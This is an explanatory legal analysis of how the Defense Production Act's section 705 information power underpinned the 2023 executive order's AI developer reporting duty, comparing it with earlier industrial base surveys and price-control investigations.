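# The Defense Production Act as the legal basis for AI developer reporting

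## What is the Defense Production Act, and why did an order on AI rely on it?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) is a United States statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. It lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers, pay businesses to expand production, and require them to supply information about what they do. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden used the information power in Executive Order 14110 ("the 2023 order"), which told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful AI models report on how they trained, secured and tested them. The companies affected included OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

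Biden needed a legal basis for requiring reports on AI safety tests, and Congress had not passed a law for AI. His order relied instead on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War production law that was not an obvious choice for this purpose.

### Why an executive order needs a statute behind it

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually addressed to officials. Biden could instruct the Secretary of Commerce, who worked for him, but OpenAI was a private company. The president has no power over private citizens and their rights unless the Constitution or a statute grants it, according to a House committee quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2014).

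Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal force only if it rests on Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's own powers, or on a power that Congress has delegated. Orders that rest on the Constitution alone tend to concern foreign relations or the military, and few domestic orders rest on it alone. Richards uses the DPA as his example of delegation. In April 2020, Trump cited it in an order meant to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic.

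The leading case on the rule also involves the DPA, which the president in that case chose not to use. In April 1952, a few hours before a nationwide steel strike was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman's lawyers argued that the danger gave him inherent power to act. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote that such a power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and found it in neither. The DPA, then less than two years old, allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them and called the procedure "much too cumbersome".

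Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case has had more influence than Black's. Jackson sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his act, and courts then give him the most latitude. When Congress has been silent, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". His power is lowest when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. By citing the DPA, Biden claimed the strongest of these positions. That claim depends on how well the statute fits what the 2023 order demanded, which is the subject of most of the legal argument over the order.

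President Biden had no statute to cite that dealt more directly with AI reporting. As late as June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), no federal law had established broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI, and recent Congresses had passed mostly narrower provisions. None of those provisions required developers to report on their models, so any such requirement had to rest on an older, more general law.

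### From Korean War mobilization to three titles

Congress passed the DPA on 8 September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, trace its design to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which the government had used to manage industry during the Second World War. The 1942 act let the president give military orders priority over private deliveries, allocate materials, and obtain the information, records and reports he needed to enforce the act. The power to question companies is therefore as old as the modern power to direct them, and was created to support it. Much of this authority lapsed after 1945. Truman asked for a new version in 1950, telling Congress that the nation's military and economic preparedness were inseparable.

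The original DPA was far broader than the law that Biden used. It had seven parts, or titles, which let the president requisition property, ration consumer goods, fix wages and prices, force the settlement of some labor disputes and control consumer and real estate credit. Most of these powers lasted less than three years. According to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), the titles on wages, prices and labor disputes lapsed on 30 April 1953, and those on requisition and credit on 30 June. The seizure power that Truman had found too cumbersome lapsed with them.

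Titles I, III and VII survived. Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history of the Act from 1950 to 2020, notes that it has given every president since Truman a tool for national security problems. Under a sunset clause, most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so more than 50 times, occasionally late. When Biden signed the 2023 order, the next expiry date was 30 September 2025.

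Under Title I, which covers priorities and allocations, the president can require a company to accept an order and fill it before anyone else's, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Most of this is routine. Neenan and Nicastro report that the Defense Department puts a priority rating in virtually every eligible contract and has used the power for programs such as the B-2 bomber and mine-resistant vehicles. A supplier must fill a "DO" rated order before unrated ones, and a "DX" rating, which few programs receive, outranks a DO. Civilian agencies also use Title I, as the health department did in April 2020 for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators.

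Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies for companies that can make something needed for national defense. For example, in September 2023, a month before the AI order, the Defense Department signed a $90 million agreement with the Albemarle Corporation to expand lithium mining in the United States. Before the government can make purchases or pay subsidies, the president normally has to determine personally that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide the item in time on its own.

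Title VII holds the Act's general provisions, including definitions, rules for voluntary agreements between competitors, and the sunset clause. Its section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person when he needs it to administer or enforce the Act. President Barack Obama delegated this power to the Secretary of Commerce in 2012. Within the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, exercises it. BIS uses it mainly for industrial base surveys, which are mandatory questionnaires that help it follow trends in an industry and identify manufacturing abilities that the country is losing. Neenan and Nicastro explain that officials need a detailed picture of what industry can make before they can sensibly use the Act's other powers, above all those in Title III.

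Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government direct production, Title III lets it fund production, and section 705 lets it only collect information. People often speak of a president "invoking the DPA" without saying which part, and for AI the difference is large. Under Title I, the government can tell a company whose order to fill first. Under section 705, Commerce can require a company to answer its questions, but it can't license a model, reorder a developer's work or stop a release. Bloomberg Law's phrase "crisis powers" therefore fits the ventilator contract much better than it fits a section 705 request for information.

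### What section 4.2 asked for, and on what authority

*Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies in the order. The reporting duty took up part of one section, 4.2. There, Biden gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports on model weights, training computation and red-team tests from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Model weights are the huge set of numbers that developers adjust during training until the model's outputs fit the training data, and someone who steals them has in effect stolen the model. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, and is a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be. A red-team test is a structured attempt to find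 a model's flaws or dangerous abilities, often by people acting as attackers. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order used fixed amounts of computation to determine which models and clusters counted.

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples in the text include helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons and evading human control through deception. Safeguards against misuse do not exempt a model, because the definition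 is based on its underlying abilities rather than on the product customers use.

Biden cited the DPA for this part of section 4.2 without naming a specific provision. Lawyers at the firm Covington pointed this out within days and judged section 705 the most relevant. They were surely right, because the order requires "information, reports, or records", which section 705 covers, and the reporting duty neither gives government orders priority nor spends any money. The drafters also borrowed the Act's vocabulary. The stated purpose was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. The president needed the word "availability", which concerns supply, because he was relying on a production law, whereas an agency with its own AI safety statute would have had little need for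 it.

The rest of section 4.2, subsections (c) to (e), relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It gives a president wide control over dealings that involve foreign parties once he has declared a national emergency, and Biden used one declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. These subsections deal with cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power. Biden told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Foreign firms that resell American cloud services would have to verify the identities of their foreign customers.

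The order based its cloud rules on IEEPA, not the DPA. Biden made this clear in a letter to the Speaker of the House on the day of the order, in which he reported subsections (c) and (d) as measures under IEEPA and (e) as the grant of IEEPA powers to carry them out. He did not mention the duties of AI developers, because they did not rely on IEEPA. Some early commentary missed this distinction, including Covington's summary, which put the cloud rules under the DPA along with everything else.

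The split also helps to explain the choice of the DPA. IEEPA suits cases where a foreign customer rents American machines, but it is a poor fit for an American company that trains its own model in an American data center. Section 705 of the DPA applies to "any person" and requires no declared emergency, and the department that Biden wanted to do the work already had the authority to use it. The order doesn't explain why he chose the DPA, but it is hard to name another existing statute that would have worked as well.

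### A survey power or a wartime law?

Biden's order can be described either as Commerce applying a routine survey power to an industry it had not surveyed in this way before, or as the president using a wartime production law to regulate a technology that Congress had left alone.

An opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the order forcefully presented the second description, asking, "What does this have to do with defense production?" It argued that Congress had wisely declined to authorize special regulation of AI. It also argued that the DPA exists to secure critical goods in war or emergency, but that the country was not at war and, if AI was an emergency, it was not a temporary one.

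The Defense Production Act can be used in peacetime. Congress kept three of its titles in force after the Korean War, and administrations of both parties have used them outside wartime. The Federal Emergency Management Agency placed 515 priority-rated orders and contracts after the hurricanes of 2017, Levin told Congress, and Biden used Title I during the infant formula shortage of 2022. Even the stronger powers in Title I do not require a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would add that requirement, which would be unnecessary if the law already had one.

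The question about defense production is harder to answer. Earlier uses of the DPA for hurricane repairs and infant formula at least concerned the supply of goods, whereas a report on whether a model can help someone build a weapon mostly concerns harm. The DPA had prompted similar disputes before, when critics accused Biden of stretching it to cover clean energy and others defended him.

It also matters whether the order required companies to test their models or only to report information. Until the government's standards institute, NIST, published guidance on testing, section 4.2 required a company to report the results of any relevant tests it had conducted, so a developer that had run none had none to report. Once the guidance existed, the company was to report how its model performed in tests based on it. It could hardly do that without running the tests, so at that point the duty to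 report starts to look like a duty to test. Covington read section 4.2 as requiring red-team tests as well as reports on them, which is broader than what the text required before the guidance.

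## What does section 705 let the government demand?

Section 705 of the DPA covers much more than the reports and records that the 2023 order demanded. It is codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555 under the heading *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. Subsection (a) contains the power, and the other four subsections deal with documents, penalties, confidentiality and the rights of people who receive a subpoena. Congress last amended the section in December 2003, and the Congressional Research Service still quoted its central phrase as current law in August 2026.

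### What officials can ask for, and from whom

Section 705(a) lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation is a general rule that applies to everyone it describes, such as all companies above a certain size. A subpoena is a formal demand to a particular person. The words "or otherwise" allow simpler methods, so BIS can send a questionnaire to the companies in an industry and require them to answer. The subsection does not rank these methods, so it does not require officials to prefer a single survey to a standing rule, or the reverse.

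Section 705 lets the president require a person, by regulation, subpoena or other means, to supply information, write reports and keep records. The president can also inspect books, premises and other property, and take testimony under oath. An ordinary survey uses only the mildest of these powers, but section 705 would also let officials inspect a factory or a data center and question its engineers under oath.

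The list in section 705 lets the president require a company to write down what it knows and keep records of what it does, but it does not expressly let the president make the company run tests to learn something new. Section 4.2 of the 2023 order therefore had less support from this list the closer it came to requiring tests.

Congress included some protections for people who must comply. Under subsection (b), a company can keep its original files where they are if it sends a copy that it certifies under oath or agrees with the government on what the files contain. Witnesses receive the same fees and mileage as those in federal court. Subsection (e) lets anyone who receives a subpoena bring a lawyer and make a record of the testimony.

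The power extends to "any person", which the Act defines to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations, other organized groups, and state and local governments. When BIS published its survey rules in the Federal Register (2015), it said the term covers universities, charities and labor unions. It added federal agencies on the ground that Congress's word "includes" left the list open. People with only a remote link to the industry under study may also have to answer, such as a company that sells raw material to a supplier's supplier, or someone who only researches a technology or gives advice about it. An AI developer is therefore not exempt just because it has never sold anything to the military.

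*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concludes that section 705 could in theory justify a broad range of efforts to track AI hardware and the creation of AI models. The section does cover a broad range of methods and people, but it sets stricter limits on the purpose for which officials can seek the information.

### Administering the Act and studying industry

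Under the original wording, the president can demand whatever is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the DPA and the regulations and orders issued under it. For example, officials might check whether a steel mill is filling priority-rated orders before others, as Title I requires, or find out who can already make a component before they pay for a new production line under Title III. The phrase "in his discretion" leaves most of the judgment to the president, but the information must still serve the DPA, so general curiosity about an industry would not be enough.

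Since 2003 subsection (a) has also mentioned industry studies. By that year Commerce had been making companies answer surveys for nearly two decades, and Executive Order 12656 of November 1988 had directed it to analyze the industrial base under the authority of the DPA. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2003* (2003) noted that section 705 covered the enforcement and administration of the Act but did not specifically refer to the studies Commerce did under the 1988 order. The committee proposed adding a reference to them as one of three "minor" changes that the Act's most regular users had requested.

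At a Senate hearing on 5 June 2003, Karan Bhatia, a deputy under secretary at Commerce, testified that the department had already used section 705 for its industry assessments (Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, *Reauthorization of the Defense Production Act*, 2003). He was confident that Congress had intended this, but thought it would help to make the intent explicit. Congress made the change that December in section 4 of *108th Congress Public Law 195*, headed "Clarification of Presidential Authority". Under the new sentence, the president's authority "includes" gathering information for studies of "the capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense".

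That sentence may only give an example of what administering the Act involves, in which case a study should have some connection to the Act's other powers. Or it may stand on its own, so that Commerce can study an industry's capabilities even if nobody expects to place a priority order or pay a subsidy. The word "includes", the heading and Bhatia's testimony support the narrower reading, because everyone involved described the change as a clarification.

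The choice makes little practical difference to a genuine industry study, which Congress has now expressly approved. It matters more when officials want information for another reason, such as monitoring a product for dangers. They must then show either that they are studying what an industry can do for the national defense or that the information helps them administer another part of the DPA.

### Limits that BIS checks for itself

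Congress told the president to issue regulations ensuring that two conditions are met before officials use section 705. A "competent authority" must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and officials must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has "adequate and authoritative data" available.

BIS implemented both conditions in its 2015 rules (15 CFR part 702). Under section 702.2, BIS cannot send out a survey until it has established the survey's scope and purpose and confirmed that they fit its powers under the DPA. BIS's own staff decide whether the agency has met these conditions. The White House budget office provides an outside check by reviewing surveys under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

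Despite the rule against duplication, a company may have to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) facts that it has already given to another part of the government. BIS asks whether adequate data are available to BIS, not whether another agency holds them. *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, BIS's 2025 statement in support of its survey program, gives an example. The Census Bureau collects some basic corporate data, but the law bars it from releasing information on specific companies, so BIS has to ask for itself.

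These conditions would rule out an inquiry that had no defined purpose or that only repeated data BIS already held. They do not directly limit how many questions officials ask, how often they ask them or how sensitive the answers are. Subsection (a) does not limit the government to asking once. When BIS described its surveys as "one-time exercises" in 2015, it was describing its practice.

### How the power reaches BIS

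Congress gave the section 705 power to the president, who delegated it to agency heads through *Executive Order 13603* (2012). Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) calls the order essentially the government's operating manual for the DPA. Section 104(d) of the order tells the Secretary of Commerce to analyze how well the industrial base can support the national defense, and to recommend policies that would make particular industries more competitive internationally. Section 802 gives each agency head the president's Title VII powers, including section 705, with some exceptions, for the work the order assigns to that agency. Agency heads can delegate these powers further, and within Commerce, BIS runs the surveys.

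The 2012 order also revoked the passage of the 1988 order that had troubled the House committee, but section 104(d) repeats its substance. In March 2026, President Trump's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* amended the 2012 order's section on energy supplies, section 203, to let the Secretary of Energy use a power there that had belonged to Commerce.

Section 802 of the order lists the matters for which agencies can use subpoenas under section 705. They include the priority and funding powers in parts II and III, and an annual report on offsets, which are the side benefits that buyers demand in arms deals. The list omits part I, which includes industry studies. A company resisting a subpoena could therefore argue that President Obama had withheld subpoena power for Commerce's surveys.

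BIS can reasonably answer that the order says the delegated powers "shall include" the listed subpoenas, which does not exclude others. The order also states that it creates no rights that private parties can enforce against the government. BIS evidently believes it has the power, because its 2015 rules provide for subpoenas when a company ignores a survey. If a court disagreed, a president could fix this by adding a few words to the order.

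### Answering a survey, or refusing

When BIS proposed Part 702 in March 2015, two members of the public commented. One thought that people might call the DPA outdated, and the other wrote mainly about insurance law. BIS made no substantive changes, and the rules took effect on 14 August 2015. BIS maintained that the rules created no new duty, since the DPA already obliged companies to answer. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still lists the same six sections.

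Under these rules, anyone who receives a survey must return a complete and adequate response by the deadline. A company that gives only totals when BIS has asked for specific figures has not complied. It also cannot refuse to answer because of a confidentiality agreement with a customer or supplier, since the duty to answer overrides private contracts. BIS treats all survey answers as confidential under section 705(d).

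BIS may excuse a company that has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the subject of the survey, closed more than 12 months earlier, or has been in business for less than a year. It may also excuse a company if replying would be impractical or take an undue amount of time. Exemptions are discretionary, so an AI company only months old could request one but would not be entitled to it. Companies can also request more time, generally no more than two weeks, but the original deadline stands until BIS grants an extension.

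If a company doesn't answer, BIS can issue a subpoena for the missing information. If the company still refuses, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to comply, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. Section 705 doesn't limit that punishment. Section 706 also lets the government ask a court to enforce any provision of the DPA without issuing a subpoena first. The Attorney General controls all litigation under the Act, so BIS needs the Justice Department's support before it can take anyone to court.

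Refusal can also be a crime. Under subsection (c), a person who willfully fails to do what section 705 or its rules require faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 in 1992, and a House bill introduced in this Congress would raise it to $100,000. The word "willfully" should protect a company that makes an honest mistake. A $10,000 fine would be trivial for a large AI developer, so the possibility of contempt or a prison sentence is a much stronger reason to reply.

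The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out these penalties in its 2015 rule but cited no prosecution for ignoring a survey. Its 2025 statement also suggests that enforcement is not strict, because it assumed for planning purposes that only 75% of the companies that receive compulsory surveys would respond. Some of the others would qualify for an exemption, but probably not all of them. BIS probably tolerates some non-response, at least from companies whose answers it doesn't need.

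### An ordinary survey, from request to report

A survey usually begins when another part of the government, such as the Defense Department, the armed forces, the Department of Homeland Security or NASA, asks BIS to find out whether American companies can still make something, or who their suppliers are. According to BIS, many agencies can no longer afford such studies, and they lack either the analysts or the legal authority to require answers. BIS and the requesting agency choose together whom to survey.

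The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then drafts the questions and tests them on government and university experts and on companies in the industry. For its microelectronics survey, it did this testing remotely. BIS revises the form based on the comments and sends it to the White House budget office for clearance. Each company receives a letter and a fact sheet, with directions to a web page that has the survey in Excel and PDF. BIS told microelectronics companies that federal law required them to reply and that it would publish their answers only in aggregate. The bureau's *Industrial Base Surveys* page adds that individual answers will not affect a company's eligibility for government funding.

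Most of the questions are about ordinary business matters: employment, suppliers, production, finances, research spending, investment and the effect of export controls. BIS usually asks for three years of past data and an estimate for the next year. Small companies can skip some parts or give less detail. A company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct, and BIS can send back an inadequate form.

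BIS estimates that a survey takes a company 8 to 14 hours, averaging 11. It plans to send forms to about 28,000 companies a year, which would mean 308,000 hours of work if they all replied. At a 75% response rate, it estimates the labor cost at about $13.3 million. That figure is probably low, since BIS values the time at a federal employee's basic hourly pay and leaves out overhead and outside lawyers. BIS estimates that the government would need four full-time employees and spend a total of about $577,000 a year.

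The same program can cover very different industries. BIS's 2025 statement lists five assessments since its previous approval: a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" and surveys of influenza vaccines, drug ingredients, older types of computer chip and microelectronics.

Staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) check the answers, combine them, and write up findings and recommendations. BIS typically delivers the final report within 12 to 18 months of the agency's formal request. Respondents can ask for a copy of the public version. *Project Overview* (2022), a BIS fact sheet for survey recipients, also directs them to a web page where BIS posts the results of most of its assessments.

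## How had the survey power been used in peacetime before AI?

The government first used section 705 to enforce wartime price controls and later to study industries. The later use matters more for AI because Congress amended the section in 2003 to confirm that Commerce could conduct these studies. That amendment supported the AI reporting duty to the extent that the duty resembled them.

### Inspecting a car dealer's records

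In March 1952, agents of the Office of Price Stabilization, which enforced price ceilings during the Korean War, spent about ten days examining the records of Westside Ford, a car dealer in Seattle. When they suggested microfilming the records, the dealer refused to allow this or any further inspection. The agency's local enforcement director then issued a subpoena for documents on every new car the dealer had sold since 19 December 1950. The dealer ignored the subpoena, a district court ordered it to produce the records, and it appealed.

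In *Westside Ford, Inc. v. United States* (1953), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the company. It held that officials could demand records without first having grounds to suspect a violation, and that they could copy what they inspected. Section 705(a) does not mention copying, but the court read it as leaving both the subjects and the means of investigation to the president's discretion.

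The court even allowed a demand whose relevance it found unclear. The agency wanted to know what Westside Ford had spent preparing new cars for delivery, because some dealers charged customers for preparation they never did. The dealer replied that the rules controlled prices, not profits, so its costs were irrelevant. The judges found this argument plausible but upheld the demand because the records might reveal a violation.

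The case also shows that a company gains little from the requirement that a competent authority define the scope and purpose of an inquiry. The court accepted a form that the enforcement director had filled in before the inspection began, even though it covered practically all of the dealer's new-car business and he never served it on the dealer. In the court's view, the requirement exists to restrain officials from aimless investigations, and a company can learn what to produce from the subpoena itself. This old precedent therefore supports BIS when it defines the scope and purpose of its own surveys.

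*Westside Ford* is a generous ruling for the government, but the agency was enforcing specific price ceilings, and its regulations already required dealers to keep sales records. *In re Bleichfeld Bag & Burlap Co* (1952), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York, was similar. The agency wanted nearly 17 months of a burlap company's sales invoices, which the price regulations also required the company to keep. By the time the Ninth Circuit decided *Westside Ford* in July 1953, the power to control prices had lapsed. Section 705 survived, but the government had far fewer rules to enforce with it.

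### About two surveys a year

Presidents invoked the Act less often after the Korean War, as Levin told Congress, but Commerce's industry studies eventually became routine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement* for a telecommunications survey, written around the end of 2010, reports about 42 assessments over the previous 20 years. Their subjects included biotechnology, machine tools, counterfeit electronics, encryption products and the space industry.

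The pace has hardly changed since. Commerce completed or was still working on 17 industrial base assessments in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or a little over two a year. That count comes from *Defense Production Act*, a June 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The count probably includes the January 2024 survey of AI developers, which falls within those years.

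Surveys are a small part of what the government does under the Act. Over the same period, the departments placed more than 2.5 million priority ratings on contracts and orders under Title I. The Defense Department placed 84% of them, while Commerce placed only 13 ratings. Under Title III, the departments made 222 investments worth about $3.2 billion. The government used the power to allocate materials only once, when President Trump issued an order in April 2020 to stop companies from hoarding or exporting masks and other medical supplies.

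Other agencies ask Commerce for assessments, and Congress, the president or an industry can too. Commerce officials told GAO that whoever asks for an assessment pays for it. Some assessments cover traditional defense suppliers. For example, the Defense Department and NASA jointly started one on rocket propulsion companies, and Commerce and NASA started another on the civil space industry.

Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which coordinates use of the Act across the government, complained to GAO that past assessments had been too narrow to reveal all the shortfalls in the industrial base. Surveys tend to be narrow because each one begins when an office pays BIS to answer a question about one industry.

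### The 2011 telecommunications survey

The closest precedent for the AI reports was a BIS study requested by the Defense Department, which relied on commercial telephone and internet networks and worried about the foreign equipment in them. The department wanted help managing the risks to its information and weapons systems. BIS spent several months drafting the questions, with advice from the National Security Agency, other agencies, national laboratories, AT&T and the carrier Qwest.

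BIS told the White House budget office that it planned to survey about 900 companies in January 2011. It expected each to spend 14 hours on the form and put the government's own costs at about $123,000. The survey went out in April. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security Assessment*, a one-page summary of the study, 89 network operators supplied information, including telephone companies, cable operators, internet providers and data center operators. An expert quoted in Bloomberg's *Obama Invokes Cold-War Security Powers to Unmask Chinese Telecom Spyware*, a news story from late 2011, said that the survey had gone to dozens of companies. BIS had therefore probably cut its list, so the 89 responses don't imply that most companies refused.

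Companies were required to reply, and the first page of a draft questionnaire sets out the criminal penalties for not responding. The draft is nearly 60 pages long, so it would probably take longer to complete than the estimated 14 hours. Many of its questions are about supply, such as which brands of equipment a company had installed, how much of each, and how long it expected the equipment to last.

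Other questions are about security. The draft asks how a company protects its network control centers from cyberattack, which outside firms can work inside its network, and from which countries. It asks whether the company tests software updates before installing them, and whether those tests cover security. It also asks how many times in each year from 2007 to 2010 staff found unauthorized hardware, or hidden functions that could copy, alter or redirect data. The version Bloomberg saw had similar questions and also asked which equipment makers offered the steepest discounts. American officials suspected that the Chinese government was subsidizing such discounts to get Chinese equipment into American networks.

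The companies objected more to handing over the answers than to the questions. Several hesitated because they had learned that Chinese hackers broke into the Commerce unit in charge of the survey in an earlier attack, in 2006, according to an unnamed former official cited by Bloomberg. Commerce refused the companies' request for specific protocols to protect their data, but it extended the 10 June deadline after companies raised concerns about how it would handle the data.

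Two trade groups, the U.S. Telecom Association and CTIA, also complained to the Secretary of Commerce in a letter of 8 June. They said they were "deeply concerned by the lack of information" about how the government would use and share the data. They thought using the Defense Production Act made this worse, because the industry had traditionally cooperated with the government on security voluntarily. AI developers would later have similar reasons to worry, since government records of how they protect their models would be useful to anyone trying to steal one.

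BIS had planned to publish a report in August 2011 and offer respondents a copy. Instead, it restricted the report to authorized staff at the Defense Department and other designated agencies, and released only the summary to the public. A former government cybersecurity official told Bloomberg that the answers would show the authorities who made which parts of the nation's networks. The restriction makes it hard to tell how the authorities used that information.

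### Three inquiries into computer chips

In 2021, a shortage of computer chips was stopping production at American car plants. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wanted to find the bottlenecks and learn whether anyone was hoarding chips. Fortune (2021) reported that her staff had been asking companies for business data for months, but many had refused. On 24 September, BIS published the *Notice of Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), which gave companies 45 days to reply.

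The request was voluntary and went to American and foreign chip designers, manufacturers, suppliers and users. The law firm Thompson Hine traced it to a presidential mandate. Windows Central's *Chipmakers share data with U.S. government to combat global chip shortage* (2021) lists key customers, production capacity and inventories among the subjects, and reports that TSMC, one of the world's largest chipmakers, pushed back. Raimondo warned that she might use the Defense Production Act if companies did not answer. She said she did not want to compel anyone, but if they refused, "then they’ll leave me no choice" (Taipei Times, 2021).

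The warning seems to have partly worked. Raimondo called the heads of the major chip producers, and on the day of the deadline she told Bloomberg that all of them had promised to comply. She was optimistic that she would not need the Act. The Commerce Department received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chipmaker. It published the main results, among them that buyers' median demand for chips was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. But the chipmakers were not going to hand over sensitive customer data, according to the motoring site WhichCar, which cited *Automotive News*. Companies could not have chosen to withhold that data under a compulsory survey.

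Raimondo never had to use section 705, so the episode is weak evidence of what the section allows and better evidence of how officials use it as a threat. A company that expects a subpoena has a reason to cooperate before one arrives, and a count of surveys would miss this effect.

Congress had meanwhile ordered a study of whether the American microelectronics industry could support the national defense, almost exactly the kind of study that the 2003 amendment describes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Microelectronics Assessments* describes a mandatory survey of companies on the manufacture, design and end use of microelectronics. BIS finished its first report in December 2023 and went on to study the materials and equipment that chipmakers need.

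That report led Raimondo to ask for another survey, this time on older generations of chips. Cars, medical devices and telecommunications equipment use these chips, and the government feared that American companies had come to depend on Chinese factories for them. BIS announced the survey in December 2023 under section 705 and began it in January 2024, the same month it surveyed AI developers. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), BIS sent the survey to a representative sample of American industry to find out where companies got the chips and how many came from China. BIS also collected data from 22 organizations that supply chips.

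Companies that are legally required to answer can still report only what they know. About half of the companies could not determine whether their products contained any chips from Chinese factories, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Publishes Assessment on the Use of Mature-Node Chips* (2024), and the head of the agency called them "shockingly unaware" of where their chips came from.

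BIS published its findings on 6 December 2024, less than a year after the survey began. At least two thirds of respondents' products probably contained Chinese-made chips, but these made up only about 2.8% of all the chips by number and 1.3% by value. BIS also found that China's growing capacity had begun to push down prices, which could weaken American suppliers. It said the findings would inform later policy.

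### How the AI reporting duty compares

The table compares these cases with the duty the 2023 order placed on AI developers, including the quarterly reports in the 2024 proposed rule. All but the 2021 request were compulsory.

| Inquiry | One-off or continuing | Existing or planned activity | Capacity or product safety | Who asked for it | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications survey, 2011 | One-off | Existing, with a short projection | Equipment supply and network security | Defense Department | One-page summary; full report restricted |
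| Semiconductor request, 2021 | One-off | Mainly existing | Capacity, demand and stocks | Commerce, under a presidential mandate | Yes |
| Microelectronics assessment, 2023 | One-off, with follow-up work | Mainly existing | Capacity | Congress | Yes |
| Older-generation chip survey, 2024 | One-off | Existing | Sources of supply | Secretary of Commerce | Yes |
| AI reporting duty, 2023–2024 | One survey, then proposed quarterly reports | Both, looking six months ahead | Both, with much on safety and security | Presidential order | None provided for in the proposed rule |

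Presidents had been involved before. GAO lists the president among those for whom Commerce has carried out assessments, and only one of the four earlier inquiries in the table began with a defense agency. President Biden's order went further than usual. BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register (2024) that the order dictated much of the information companies would have to report. In 2011, by contrast, the Defense Department brought BIS a problem, and BIS worked out the questions with outside experts.

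The government had also kept survey results from the public, as it did with the telecommunications report. That precedent suits AI well, because a public account of how companies protect their model weights would mostly help people trying to steal them.

The proposed quarterly reports were a much bigger change. BIS has surveyed the chip industry several times, but each survey was separate and addressed a different question. The price controls of the 1950s imposed a continuing duty to keep records, but that duty ended with the controls. Commerce also collects data on offsets from arms exporters every year in peacetime, but Congress specifically requires the annual report for which the data is collected, and it gave Commerce no such instruction for AI.

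The proposed reports would also have taken far more work. BIS estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for all the companies, and thought that no more than 15 exceeded the reporting thresholds at the time. With 15 companies reporting, that would average about 333 hours each per year, whereas a telecommunications company in 2011 had a one-time burden of 14 hours. The AI companies had the resources to do this work, but the difference suggests something closer to regular supervision than to a survey.

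BIS's ordinary surveys had already asked for projections, but from companies that were already in the industry. Under the proposed rule, a company would have had to report simply because it planned a large enough training run within the next six months. It would also have had to come forward itself instead of waiting for BIS to write to it.

The questions about safety are the hardest to match to earlier surveys, but the 2011 survey included some like them. BIS used section 705 to ask companies how they protected their systems, what tests they ran on software and what suspicious behavior they had found. Questions to AI developers about cybersecurity and the protection of model weights are similar. A critic might still say that industrial surveys count factories and suppliers and have nothing to do with whether a product is dangerous, but that is too simple given what BIS asked in 2011.

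The 2023 order's requirement to report red-team results went further than the earlier inquiries in the table, none of which asked companies to report how their own products could help users cause harm, such as by making a biological weapon. The 2011 inquiry concerned outsiders who might tamper with networks on which the Defense Department relied. The 2023 order covered dangers from an AI model whether or not the military ever used it.

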